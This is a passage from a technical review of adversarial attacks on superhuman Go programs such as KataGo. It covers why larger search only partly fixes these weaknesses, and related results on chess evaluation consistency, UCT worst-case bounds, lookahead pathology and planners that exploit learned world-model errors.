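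The experiments used two kinds of attack. A policy attack succeeds if the program plays a sound move in the original position but plays a move that costs at least 0.5 in winning chances in the altered one, even though the original move would still have been good there. A value attack succeeds if the program's estimate of its winning chances is roughly right in the original position but wrong by at least 0.5 in the altered one.

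Each game yields about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many for the examiner to check. For the value attack, a simple inequality removes most of them. Let $V$ be the examiner's estimate, $v$ the estimate of the program under attack, $s$ the original position and $s'$ the altered one. A success needs $|v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.5$ and $|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$, and therefore

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \;\ge\; 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

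Testing this doesn't require running the examiner on $s'$, and it eliminates more than 99% of the candidates. A similar filter works for the policy attack.

Lan and colleagues tested how search affects these attacks on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, with KataGo as the target. The table shows the percentage of games in which the attack succeeded:

| KataGo's visits | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, up to two stones | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two stones |
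|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 5 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

These percentages overstate KataGo's weakness, because an attack counts as a success if it works at any single position in a game, so the trend is more informative. With 50 visits, search stopped most of the one-stone policy attacks, but KataGo still blundered in 13 of the 19 games when the attack could use two stones. Very small searches didn't help against the policy attack, and 5 visits may have made KataGo slightly worse than no search, though the difference is only three games.

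In one example, Black could kill a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two meaningless stones, KataGo, playing Black with 50 visits, saved four of its own stones instead. The winning move's prior had become too small for the search to discover within 50 visits that the move was good.

The researchers also asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm all the blunders that the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search. Search tends to avoid the most obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are subtler.

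Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and in the altered history KataGo itself has just played a seemingly pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could win much more easily, for example by making it resign.

The objection is right about what a real opponent could do, and Lan and colleagues provide some evidence that the move history matters: many of the policy attacks work because the network relies too heavily on the last move. Averaging the network's priors with those for the same board and a reordered history cut the attacks' success rate without search from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The altered history explains part of the weakness, but most of the attacks still worked.

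The experiment also says little about KataGo at full strength. It stopped at 50 visits, before the point where KataGo becomes superhuman.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into the positions they found, and they suggest training an opponent to do so. The cyclic adversary shows that such steering is possible, although it exploits a different weakness. It starts from an empty board and, using only its own legal moves, reaches positions that KataGo misjudges.

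## How the attack fares as the victim searches more

### One game, from lure to capture

In *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, Kellin Pelrine comments on a typical game in which an earlier version of the cyclic adversary, playing White, beat KataGo, which was using 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90%. Pelrine thinks a strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position.

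At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary started a small group that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it mostly played near the edge and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it ignores many of the adversary's moves there. At move 74 the adversary began using its "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo's stones in the top left joined into a ring, and the adversary slowly closed in around it.

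Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were straightforward, and Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo didn't, and the game went on for another 109 moves before the adversary won by 83.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also tracked KataGo's predictions through its games. In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In one game against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at 250, above 99% at 254, below 1% at 266, 99% at 268 and below 1% at 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. KataGo therefore detected the danger on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's own predictions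 changed much more slowly and were less confident.

### Win rates from no search to ten million visits

The final version of the adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing banned? | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 (no search) | no | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
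| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

(The intervals are exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, intervals for the number of wins.)

The attack works at least as well without the ban on early passing, so it doesn't depend on odd behaviour caused by the ban. It does need room for a ring. When the adversary played KataGo with 8,192 visits on smaller boards, it built rings and won games only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

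The win rate clearly falls between 4,096 visits and a million. It may fall again between a million and ten million, but the difference is only 41 wins against 36 and the intervals overlap heavily.

The two largest searches ran on parallel threads, 10 at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million, so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make a program weaker, so KataGo might have done somewhat better at ten million visits with fewer threads.

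KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The eight sample games with this much search in *Cyclic attack* lasted between 306 and 553 moves, so at an hour per move, KataGo's half of a game would take about six to twelve days. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals. Almost nobody could run KataGo this way in practice, and it would still lose most of its games to this adversary.

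The adversary doesn't need a large search of its own. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and using more may have made it weaker.

In Elo terms, winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and winning 72% to a lead of about 160. Increasing the victim's search from 4,096 visits to ten million, a little over 11 doublings, therefore reduced the adversary's lead by about 460 points, or roughly 40 points per doubling (30 to 50, given the uncertainty in the 72% result). In matches between KataGo networks, each doubling added about 150 points. This comparison is very rough, since the 150 comes from a weaker network and smaller budgets, and the gains from search may shrink at very large budgets. But it suggests that extra search helps much less against this attack than it does in ordinary play.

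### Is the extra search responsible?

The attack's falling win rate doesn't by itself show that search helps KataGo judge rings correctly. Wang and colleagues discuss three confounders, other things that change as KataGo's search budget grows and could also lower the win rate.

One possible explanation is that the adversary's model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's search, so it becomes less accurate as the search grows. Another is that the adversary has not practised against such large searches. A million visits is about 8 times the largest budget in its training, and ten million is about 76 times. Finally, KataGo might form fewer rings when it searches more, for reasons unrelated to recognising the danger.

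Something like this last effect seems to have happened with a very early KataGo checkpoint. As the adversary trained, it began winning less often against this weak network. Pelrine guesses that this was because the network played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack, rather than because it evaluated the positions any better.

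Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all ten, so at least at this budget it didn't win by avoiding rings.

In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let it escape. Some of these mistakes happened because the inaccurate model predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, so the adversary delayed the capture. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but these moves are also typical of a player who is far ahead and tidying up.

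The inaccurate model probably matters at a million visits too, where five of the adversary's nine losses came after it had reached a winning position. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. A fair part of the apparent benefit of search may therefore come from mistakes that a better attacker wouldn't make.

### The same positions with more search

To test the effect of search more directly, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each game, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, choosing cases where the right and wrong moves were fairly decisive. They then ran KataGo on these positions with more visits and checked which move it ranked first. They later did the same with six more positions, where the ring was three moves away from capture.

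| KataGo's visits | Winning move found (of 10) | Winning move found, capture three moves away (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in 8 of the 10 positions. In one of the remaining two, it chose a move that only postponed the decision, and in the other it still chose a losing move. The last of the six three-move positions needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits.

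The adversary doesn't play in this test, so its model of KataGo and its lack of practice against large searches can't affect whether KataGo finds the right move. The rings are also already on the board, which rules out the possibility that KataGo is just forming fewer of them. The improvement therefore has to come from the search. (KataGo had failed in all of these positions at 1,600 visits, so its score could only go up, but a steady rise from 0 to 8 is hard to put down to luck.)

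This is the best evidence that search improves robustness at budgets people could use. At the speed mentioned above, 500,000 visits take about three minutes. But the test uses traps from an older adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. An adversary that trains against larger searches might set traps that are harder to find, so the test can't show how much search would help against such an adversary.

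### Traps set further ahead

The final adversary seems to set deeper traps. The researchers compared 25 games that the older adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture of the ring. The average was 6.36 moves in the games with the smaller search and 8.36 in the games with the larger one (p = 0.014). The count was only three in six of the small-search games, and it was never below five in the large-search games.

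Some of this difference could be a selection effect, since the sample contains only games that the adversary won. KataGo with ten million visits probably escapes the shallower traps and wins those games, which leaves the deeper ones in the sample. This effect could be substantial, although Wang and colleagues argue that it can't be because the adversary wins most of its games. In the extreme case where KataGo escaped exactly the shallowest 28% of traps, selection alone could raise the average by about 1.3 moves, which is more than half of the difference. This estimate assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution with the spread seen in the small-search games.

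The adversary's training history also suggests that it learned to set deeper traps. Pelrine looked at five games against each of four victims at regular points during training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were about to run out of liberties. Most of these groups weren't rings, and KataGo could usually have saved them until just before the capture. This attack almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

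By about 270 million steps, the adversary had mostly switched to rings, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the last chance to escape and the capture, and many of the adversary's traps still had fewer. Towards the end of training, this gap grew, and the adversary began to win consistently against larger searches.

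The most extreme test used five random games that the final adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. The researchers again went back to the last position where KataGo could still have won and gave it one billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. Each search would take more than four days on consumer hardware.

Half a million visits were enough for most of the earlier positions, but a billion weren't enough for any of these, presumably mainly because the final adversary, which set these traps, had trained against much larger searches. Five positions is a very small sample, so a billion visits might still rescue up to about half of such positions. KataGo might also win some games with a billion visits, either by avoiding the trap earlier or because the adversary blunders. Still, Wang and colleagues seem right to conclude that more search alone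 is unlikely to fix the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

### Other programs

The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won some games against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%, 95% interval about 3–12%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%, 95% interval about 1–8%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. According to *Transfer*, another page on the project's website, the adversary apparently exploits a weakness that these programs share.

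These win rates are low, but far higher than a player who loses to amateurs should manage against programs that beat professionals. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies, but its opponents often played differently.

An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a forum post about the research, offers a more specific explanation. The player suggests that the programs all badly misjudge the same final positions but choose differently among moves that are almost equally good. The adversary has memorised sequences for setting up a ring against KataGo, and another program's different choices disrupt the set-up. If that's right, low transfer is weak evidence of how robust Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are, and an adversary trained against either of them would probably do much better.

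### A human attacker

Pelrine's own games support this explanation. After studying the adversary's games, he learned to carry out the attack himself, without a computer's help during play. *Human games* lists his results:

- He beat KataGo with 100,000 visits, using a newer network that should be at least as strong as the one the adversary attacked.
- He beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against it with 4,096.
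- He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.
- He beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which means nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a top human player would almost never lose to anyone.

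At 100,000 visits, the page presents only one win against each program, which shows that the attack can work at that budget but not how often. The results against JBXKata005 are much stronger evidence that the attack is reliable.

In the game against KataGo, Pelrine set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. He then had to secure the capture before KataGo defended, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo resigned at move 210.

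Pelrine didn't run the victim's network or simulate its search, so the attack doesn't require the gray-box access that the adversary had. He could also adapt when a program played an unexpected move, which may be why he did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary did, though most of his games were against a smaller search. Other players have since used the attack, and *Vision transformer* lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs it works against.

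Training the adversary took over two thousand GPU-days, but a strong player can learn its strategy from game records and use it against a program whose network is private.

### Evidence from chess

The most detailed measurements in chess concern a program's evaluations rather than its results against an attacker. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses MCTS much as AlphaZero does. The paper compared the program's evaluations of pairs of positions that should have the same value. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Playing the program's own recommended move also shouldn't change its evaluation much, because the evaluation is meant to assume the best play from both sides. If two such evaluations differ widely,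 at least one must be wrong, even if no human can tell which.

Leela Chess Zero's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often an evaluation changed by more than a given amount after the recommended move, in 400,000 positions from master-level games. (A search node here corresponds roughly to a visit.)

| Search nodes | Change above 0.25 | Change above 0.5 |
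|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 0.06% | below 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

As in Go, a small search removes most of the errors, and further improvement takes much more computation. Going from 400 nodes to 3,200 cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The decline is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each doubling of the search removes a similar fraction of the remaining failures, roughly a third to a half.

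Some of the remaining failures are serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela Chess Zero recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the positions that produce the largest disagreements. With Leela Chess Zero at 1,600 nodes, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did in the same number of positions. So a fairly simple attack can roughly cancel the benefit of eight times more search, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from rotated boards and the other from recommended moves.

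The researchers found similar failures in Stockfish, which uses a different search algorithm, so the problem isn't specific to MCTS. They also note that a program's consistency doesn't necessarily track its playing strength. Lan and colleagues found something similar in Go. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 visits, but without search its value estimates were easier to mislead than Leela Zero's. (KataGo's choice of moves, on the other hand, was the hardest to mislead of the four programs they tested.)

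An inconsistent evaluation is a weaker result than a lost game, and a real opponent might not be able to reach the positions that the genetic algorithm found, as with the altered Go positions. The closest chess equivalent to the cyclic adversary comes from an early version of the study by Timbers and colleagues, who trained a learned response that exploited their own AlphaZero in chess as well as Go. AlphaZero searched during these games, but the learned response modelled it as if it did not, just as the cyclic adversary models KataGo.

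## Why a larger search can still fail, or make the choice worse

KataGo fell into all five of the deepest traps even with a billion visits, although each position still contained a winning move. One likely reason is that the network makes the same error throughout the relevant part of the tree, so averaging over more positions doesn't remove it. The search may also rarely follow the line that leads to the refutation. In other settings, more search can make the choice worse. A search that compares options by an imperfect score tends to pick options whose scores are too high, and this problem grows with the number of options.

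### Errors that averaging can't remove

Suppose every value estimate in a subtree has the same error $b$, plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ visits, the average still has the error $b$, plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $b = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, that standard deviation falls to 0.02 after 100 visits and 0.002 after 10,000, but the shared error stays at 0.4.

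KataGo's errors about rings seem to be mostly shared across the positions it searches. A ring on the board now will still be there in nearly every position KataGo examines over the next several moves, and the network can misjudge it each time. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's predictions in games against the cyclic adversary with those in self-play, and found that averaging over thousands of positions hadn't removed the error. With 4,096 visits, the predictions in lost games were worse than in self-play for most of the game, and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

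The researchers also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on two positions that differ by a single stone, which completes the ring in only one of them. At layer 25 the activations were fairly similar, but at layer 26 a few channels differed strongly. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the original at the same channels. These channels are probably involved in the misjudgement, but the comparison doesn't show what they compute.

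David Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggests that the network learns something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up liberties or eyes until the group ends. This works for an ordinary group, but on a large ring the walk never reaches an end, so it counts the same liberties again and again. If a ring has 5 liberties and the network counts them three times, the ring seems to have 15 and looks much safer than a surrounding group with 8.

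Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. Wu estimates that the faulty method works for more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. In many of the exceptions, the group survives for other reasons. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method.

There is decent evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. Wu tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years before the attack and found that they also misjudged rings badly. Breaking the ring usually corrects KataGo's evaluation, even if the group inside stays surrounded. But nobody has traced the repeated counting inside the network, so the details are still a guess.

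Convolution can't be the whole explanation for the double counting. All of these programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. But *Adversarial policies in Go* trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and that program was vulnerable to the same attack. Rings are rare in self-play with either kind of network.

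### Strong play with systematic mistakes

Programs can be checked against perfect play in smaller games, but not in Go. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with every square below and to the right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

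In 60 games of Connect Four against itself, the standard program chose a perfect move 78.5% of the time but made a mistake in every game, usually within the first two moves. When it started from 56 random positions instead, it found a perfect move in 33 of them.

In Chomp, the program played perfectly in the sample games on square boards. A player can win on those boards with a simple strategy of taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy. In positions that had a winning move, the program found one 61% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47% of the time on a 10×11 board, and its first move was wrong in every game.

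All of these programs used search both in training and in play, so the search didn't correct the errors at the budget the researchers chose. The researchers didn't vary that budget, and a larger search would probably have fixed some of the errors. When they added the solver's moves as an extra training signal and left the search unchanged, the program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 board, 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board, and still none in Connect Four.

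The experiment also suggests how self-play can fail to correct such errors. The standard program's Connect Four games included 814 positions that the player to move should have lost against perfect play, but that player won 117 of them because the opponent also made a mistake. If similar games occur in training, the network learns that a losing position is good. Something like this may have happened with KataGo's rings. If a vulnerable ring appears in self-play, the opponent, a copy of the same network, probably won't attack it, so the ring's owner wins and the value estimate looks correct.

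Zhou and Riis made a related argument in 2022 about impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available. As Kong and colleagues summarise it, programs like AlphaZero can become champions at such games without becoming experts, because the right move depends on a global pattern that is hard to infer from self-play. In Nim, the standard example, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. If both sides play perfectly, the player to move loses exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, come to zero. That player therefore loses with heaps of 3, 5 and 6 but wins with heaps of 3, 5 and 7.

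A network can't judge a Nim position by its resemblance to others, because one extra object in any heap can reverse the result. If the network's estimates are no better than guesses, the average values of all moves drift towards the same number as the search grows. More visits then don't help until the search reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the value.

### Refutations at the end of a long line

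When a visit reaches the capture of a ring, the stones come off the board and the network's misjudgement no longer matters. But the search may almost never get that far. Suppose the refuting line is 8 plies long (a ply is one move by one player), and a tenth of the visits follow it at each ply. Then $0.1^8$ of the visits, or one in a hundred million, reach the end. On average, a search of ten million visits gets there 0.1 times, and a search of a billion gets there 10 times.

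A real search reallocates its visits, so this model can be wrong in either direction. Until the search finds the capture, the network rates the attacking moves as pointless, and they get a shrinking share of the visits. Once a few visits have found the capture, the moves leading up to it look better for the simulated opponent, so the search sends more visits that way and the correction can spread up the tree quickly.

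Under the PUCT rule, an underrated move's visits grow only with the square root of the total. For simplicity, suppose it gets exactly $\sqrt{N}$ of the first $N$ visits. When the attack needs several such moves, each one gets only the square root of the visits that reached the one before. The visits needed to try the last of them ten times therefore grow very fast:

| Underrated moves in the attack | Visits needed |
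|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 million |
| 4 | 10 million billion |

This model is rough, because the averages and priors vary along the line and the network may detect the danger before the end. But it shows why an attacker might gain a lot by setting a trap just a move or two further ahead, as the cyclic adversary seems to have learned to do.

### Traps in chess

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studied a similar weakness long before KataGo. It defines a level-$k$ trap as a position in which a player has just made a move that lets the opponent force a win within $k$ plies. In a level-5 trap, for example, the opponent can win with its third move, whatever the player does in between.

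Such traps are common in chess. The researchers took 200 grandmaster games and looked at the position after 47 plies. In about 12% of the games, the player to move could have stepped into a trap of level 5 or less. (The players mostly avoided them, of course.)

They then tested whether UCT, the form of MCTS without learned priors, recognises these traps. They gave it about as many positions as an exhaustive search would need to find the trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the move into the trap should get −1. The table shows UCT's estimates on four boards, one for each trap level:

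| Trap level | Best move according to UCT | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT scored the losing move below the best one each time, but only slightly below it at levels 5 and 7. It may not have visited the trap often enough, so the researchers started UCT inside the trap, making every visit go through it, and allowed ten times as many visits as the exhaustive search needed. This was enough at level 3. At levels 5 and 7 the estimate usually stayed above −0.15, although UCT found the level-7 win in some runs.

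UCT searched deep enough to find the traps. With the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than 5 plies ahead, and with the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than 7 plies ahead. It missed a nearby forced win because it followed promising-looking lines far into the game without checking all the replies thoroughly.

This test applies less to modern chess programs, whose networks recognise many traps immediately. AlphaZero's results against Stockfish show that MCTS with a good network can play chess extremely well. The dangerous traps are those the network doesn't recognise, and an adversary can look for them.

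The cyclic adversary can deliberately bring about the capture of a large ring, an abrupt event that can decide a game of Go. Such captures hardly ever happen in normal games, which may be why Ramanujan and colleagues seemed right to think that traps of this kind were highly unlikely in Go. They reasoned that the result depends on territory across the whole board and rarely on one abrupt event.

An exhaustive search to depth $k+1$ will always find a level-$k$ trap, so one remedy is to combine the two methods, using MCTS to choose the general direction and small exhaustive searches to check for traps a few moves ahead. In chess, these small searches take fairly little computation. With 35 moves per position, alpha-beta search can cover 6 plies by examining as few as 86,000 final positions, because it skips branches that can't affect the result.

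In Go, with 300 moves per position, a full search 8 plies deep would have to evaluate at least 16 billion positions, even with perfect pruning. A hybrid could search only, say, the 10 most relevant moves around a threatened group, which would cut this to about 20,000. But the program would have to pick the group and the moves first, and KataGo's network doesn't evaluate the ring as threatened. A hand-written rule that always checks large rings might work against the known attack, but it would do nothing about weaknesses nobody has found yet.

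### How bad the worst case is

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree that shows how slow UCT's guaranteed convergence can be. It represents a one-player problem in which the player can stop or continue at each of up to $D$ steps. Stopping immediately gives a reward of $1 - 1/D$, and the reward for stopping falls by $1/D$ with each later step. A player who continues all $D$ times gets a reward of 1.

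With $D = 10$, stopping gives a reward of 0.9 at the first step, 0.8 at the second and 0 at the last, while continuing to the end gives 1. Every step along the best path therefore looks like a mistake until the search reaches the final reward. The search initially estimates that stopping is better and uses nearly all of its visits on that option.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, applied the same construction to AlphaZero's selection rule. Let $m_d$ be the number of visits that have continued at least $d$ times. Until the search has found the final reward, the average for continuing is at least $1/D$ below the reward for stopping. The exploration bonus has to make up the difference, which requires

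$$m_{d-1} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is the exploration constant times the prior of one half that each action gets. So the number of visits roughly squares with each step back towards the root, as in the rough model for KataGo above. The search needs at least

$$2^{2^k} \text{ visits, with } k = \lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD) \rfloor,$$

to find the best reward. For $D = 20$ and $c = 2$, this is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. (The paper prints $2^{2048}$ for this case, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Simply checking every path in a binary tree of the same depth takes about a million.

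UCT's rule does even worse, because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of the visits. The original 2007 proof contained an oversight, but Orseau and Munos fixed it and the qualitative conclusion survived. Theorists usually express the result as regret, the total reward a search gives up by trying worse options instead of the best one. UCT's regret eventually grows only logarithmically, but on this tree it takes an extremely long time to reach that stage. The tree doesn't have to be very deep to cause trouble in practice. In a test reported in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021), the early rewards began to mislead UCT at a depth of 10.

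Coquelin and Munos describe UCT as too optimistic. The rewards below a branch keep changing during the search, so UCT's exploration bonus can be too small to keep it from abandoning a good branch too early. A much larger bonus near the root makes the search safer, but the search then tries all actions almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth, which removes most of the advantage of searching selectively.

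These worst-case results probably matter little in ordinary positions. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same three researchers who studied the chess traps, points out that such results don't explain why UCT succeeds in Go with a limited number of visits. In most positions, a good plan starts to look good before it is complete. The lower bound for AlphaZero's rule also assumes equal priors, no learned value estimates, and a search that keeps revisiting endings it has already seen. A network whose priors favoured continuing would solve the problem at once.

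But an adversary doesn't choose ordinary positions. In KataGo's tree, the moves that surround the ring look worthless to the simulated opponent until shortly before the capture, much like the steps along the best path in the worst-case tree. The traps KataGo faces are milder, since even the deepest involve only a handful of such moves, but a handful can still make the search fail because the number of visits it needs squares with each one.

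### When more search makes decisions worse

In the examples so far, extra search is wasted but does no harm. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes artificial games in which UCT makes good decisions with a small search and worse ones with a larger search.

In these games, every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, only one move keeps the win. The researchers generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 visits. With $\gamma = 1$, more search eventually made the decisions worse, whatever the other settings. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this effect depended on the number of moves per position and on how much the search explored, and with $\gamma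 = 0.5$ there was almost no such effect.

A broad search can fail because it averages over many lines in which one side or the other blunders. After enough blunders, the proportion of winning positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the averages for the two moves converge and the choice becomes a guess. For $\gamma = 1$ and a sufficiently large exploration bonus, the paper proves that this happens even if every evaluation is correct. More exploration helps with the worst-case tree above, but it can create this different problem.

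It isn't clear how often this happens in real games. Using Stockfish's evaluations, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a $\gamma$ above 0.9, but $\gamma$ varies over a real game, and they hadn't yet looked for the effect in chess itself. A strong policy network also directs visits away from obvious blunders, which should help. The experiments with KataGo showed no sign of the effect, and more search consistently made the adversary's task harder. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the search budget before relying on a larger search, which seems sensible.

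### Picking the most overestimated option

Extra search can also do harm when it compares many options using scores that contain errors. Suppose all the options are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The option with the highest score is then simply the one with the luckiest error:

| Options compared | Expected error of the highest score (in standard deviations) |
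|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

This makes the search overestimate the option it picks, but it doesn't by itself make the choice worse. If the true quality of the options is also normally distributed, with the same spread as the errors, on average half of the winner's lead is real and half is error. Comparing more options still finds better ones, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. The choice gets worse only if the extreme errors outgrow the extreme differences in quality. This can happen if a few options get wildly wrong scores, or if the search moves into regions where the scoring model has little training data.

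MCTS is partly protected against this because it averages value estimates, which dilutes a single estimate that is too high by chance, but not an error that the later positions share. A search may even favour moves that delay a disaster until just beyond the depth it reaches, because the value estimates for those moves stay misleadingly high. Chess programmers have long called this the horizon effect. In one lost position, KataGo searched with half a million visits and chose a move that only postponed the outcome. This looks like an example of the effect, though postponing a loss can also be reasonable.

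### Planning with a learned world model

Many robots can't simulate the consequences of their actions with exact rules as a Go program can. They may instead use a world model, a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A planner then searches for the action sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested what happens when the planner searches for longer. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences in each iteration, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost (roughly, distance from the goal) and samples the next batch near those. The researchers ran the current plan in the simulator after every iteration.

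On a task called Wall, in which an agent has to go through a door to reach the other room, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling during this decline, which means the planner rated its plans as better even as they succeeded less often.

They repeated the test with thirteen combinations of planner, world model and task. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier iteration had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. This measure somewhat overstates the harm because it counts a problem as solved if any iteration solved it, even by luck. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier, but the planner's overall success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. The decline on Wall is too large for luck to explain.

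The planner finds the world model's errors without an attacker, because plans that exploit them get the lowest predicted cost. The researchers executed 50 candidate plans from the same iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost also appeared in the true cost at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. By then the planner had found most of the real improvements, and the remaining differences in predicted cost were mostly error.

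On Wall, they also traced the error to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units per unit of action, but the position labels recorded only one unit. The world model had learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised the success rate to 0.82.

The world model's predicted cost was barely better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones, and measures of how unusual the predicted states looked did little better. This makes sense, since the planner had selected these plans because their predicted outcomes looked right.

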